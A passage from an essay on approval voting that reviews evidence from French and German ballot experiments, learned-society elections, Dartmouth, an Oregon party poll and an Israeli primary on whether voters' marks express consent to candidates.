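|---|---|---|---|
| French experiment, 2002 | 36.7% | 32.9% | 69.6% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 64.6% | 32.1% | 96.7% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 57.0% | 46.4% | 103.4% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 68.2% | 33.2% | 101.4% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 49.6% | 48.0% | 97.6% |

At least 30 per cent of the French voters must have marked neither Chirac nor Jospin. In each of the American elections, the approval shares of the two leading candidates add up to close to 100 per cent. The French had 16 candidates to choose from and the Americans had between three and seven, which explains some of the difference. Another important difference is that only the American ballots decided who won or advanced. The best evidence that people mark the candidates they accept therefore comes from the French ballots, where voters had no reason to do otherwise.

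Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim ran a similar experiment in three French towns during the 2007 election. François Bayrou, a centrist who came third in the official first round, did much better with approval ballots, and Le Pen did worse. Baujard, Igersheim and several colleagues, including Laslier, repeated the experiment in 2012 with 2,340 voters. In *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (2014), they found that the official system favours "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while approval and score ballots favour "inclusive" ones, who have broad support. François Hollande still came first in 2012, but Le Pen's daughter Marine, third in the official count, fell behind Bayrou and the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon.

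In Germany, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Ðura-Georg Granić ran experiments alongside the 2008 state election in Hesse and the 2009 federal election. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, and the experiments offered approval ballots for both. Smaller parties gained relative to the two largest. Approving a party is hard to describe as consent to a ruler, because German parties win seats in proportion to their votes and then usually form coalitions. A voter who marks two parties may be indicating which coalition she would like, which is useful information that the official ballot does not collect.

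A survey before the 2016 US presidential election, reported in *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2021), compared ballot marks with opinions more directly. It asked people their opinions of the candidates and then had them vote under choose-one, approval, score and instant-runoff rules. One group saw four candidates and another saw nine, including Bernie Sanders. Sanders won under every standard way of adding up the second group's opinions. Approval and score voting could also elect him, while choose-one and instant-runoff voting chose Hillary Clinton.

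This suggests that the approval marks reflected people's opinions fairly well, at least in identifying the winner. But the survey, like the French ballots, did not fill an office, so people might have marked different names if their second choice could have defeated their first. One of the four researchers, Aaron Hamlin, led the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting.

### Learned societies

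Several learned societies adopted approval voting in the 1980s, including the Mathematical Association of America, the American Statistical Association and The Institute of Management Sciences (TIMS). Before switching, TIMS sent members an experimental approval ballot along with the official ballot in its 1985 election. Fishburn and John Little reported in *An Experiment in Approval Voting* (1988) that approval voting would have changed the winners in two of the three contests. They were surprised that neither change fit the case advocates usually describe, in which two similar candidates split a majority.

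The results were weaker as a record of consent. In the Mathematical Association's 1987 election, 79 per cent of voters marked only one name, and 32 per cent marked the winner. Members of a learned society know the rule well and have little to gain from voting tactically, so many probably marked the only candidate they knew or cared about. A voter who leaves a name blank in such an election is more likely to have no opinion of that candidate than to refuse consent.

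IEEE, the engineers' society, adopted approval voting in the late 1980s, after a candidate nominated by petition did well against two of the board's nominees, who split the rest of the vote. It dropped the method in 2002. Brams and Fishburn, in *Going from Theory to Practice*, quote the executive director's explanation that "few of our members were using it" and that IEEE no longer needed it. He presumably meant that few members marked more than one name. If approval means consent, this is a strange complaint, since a member who accepts only one candidate and marks that name has used the ballot correctly. It shows that a board may value approval voting mainly as a way to stop vote splitting, and lose interest when the threat has passed.

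Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman, in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998), asked whether the societies' winners would also have won under other rules. They had only approval ballots, from ten three-candidate elections and mock elections, so they had to infer how voters ranked the candidates. Their model assumes that the number of names a voter marks is unrelated to her ranking. Under that assumption, ballots with one mark show how often each candidate comes first among all voters, and ballots with two marks show how often each comes last.

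The shares of voters who put each candidate first and last are enough to work out the Borda result. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, a candidate's average score is 2 plus the first-place share minus the last-place share. These shares do not always settle the pairwise contests, because different sets of rankings can produce the same shares. The model fitted seven of the ten elections, and in almost all of those the approval winner was also the Borda and Condorcet winner.

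This is reassuring to anyone who worries that approval voting elects candidates whom majorities reject, and it supports the weaker form of premise 4, that leaving out the rankings loses little. It does not support premise 3, because if the number of marks is unrelated to the ranking, a voter who marks two names has not shown that she thinks more highly of her second choice than other voters with the same ranking do. The model treats marks as parts of rankings, and rankings are the kind of information that advocates of consent wanted to replace.

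One exception is the 1999 presidential election of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, whose members study voting. The society used approval ballots and also asked voters to rank the candidates. Brams and Fishburn's *A Nail-Biting Election* (2001) reports that the approval winner was not the Condorcet winner, who would also have won under the Borda count. The margins were so small that Brams and Fishburn considered the election a toss-up.

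### What campaigners say about single marks

FairVote argues that approval voting turns into choose-one voting whenever an election matters, citing mainly evidence from students and a small party. Dartmouth College elected its student president by instant-runoff voting from 2005 to 2010 and by approval voting after that. Winners averaged 1,073 final-round votes under instant-runoff voting and 808 approvals in the first five approval elections. In 2014 and 2016, more than 80 per cent of voters marked only one name.

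The single-mark figures are strong evidence for FairVote's view, but the comparison of totals is not. The final round of an instant-runoff count includes ballots from people who ranked the winner second, third or lower. A voter who dislikes both finalists but ranks them anyway adds a vote to one of their totals, though she might not have marked either on an approval ballot. So the larger total doesn't show that more people accepted the winner. In 2009, Dartmouth's alumni voted about four to one to stop using approval voting to choose trustees.

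FairVote says that nearly nine in ten voters in contested mayoral elections with ranked ballots rank a second choice. Its later analysis of about two decades of elections, part of its comparison of the two methods, found that 71 per cent ranked more than one candidate. Both figures are well above the share who marked more than one name in St. Louis in 2025. People evidently have opinions about more candidates than they mark on approval ballots. But ranking a second candidate can't hurt the first choice and doesn't mean the voter finds the second acceptable, so a voter can do it without consenting to anything.

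In the Independent Party of Oregon's 2016 poll, voters marked an average of 1.38 names, and no presidential candidate reached a majority. The party reported that over 70 per cent of voters marked only one name. That share varied a great deal between candidates' supporters.

| Candidate | Voters who marked the candidate | Marked nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 466 | 76% |
| Hillary Clinton | 372 | 53% |
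| Bernie Sanders | 488 | 40% |

Trump's supporters were more reluctant than Sanders's to mark a second name, probably because they found fewer of the other candidates acceptable. Fear of hurting a favourite cannot be the whole explanation, since the two men finished almost level and their supporters should have been equally reluctant. Among Sanders's supporters, 28 per cent also marked Clinton. About 9 per cent of people (143) marked "None of the Above", the closest any of these ballots came to an express refusal of consent.

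The same party also asked its voters, on a ballot of the same design, which of five government transparency proposals they supported. This time voters marked nearly four on average, and at least 66 per cent supported each proposal. FairVote concludes that people mark freely when a second choice can't defeat a first. This explanation is reasonable, because the party could support all five proposals but nominate only one candidate. Another possibility is that the proposals were more popular than the politicians.

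Voters also seem to approve more candidates when there are more places to fill. In an Israeli party's primary for a list of parliamentary candidates, voters could mark up to ten names. *Proportional Ranking in Primary Elections* (2022) reports that slightly more than 60 per cent of the 4,507 ballots used all ten marks, while 13.8 per cent marked only one name. A voter in that primary could add a ninth or tenth name with little risk to her favourite, because many candidates would get a place on the list. In a mayoral election only one candidate can win, so marking a second person she would willingly be governed by may cause her favourite to lose.
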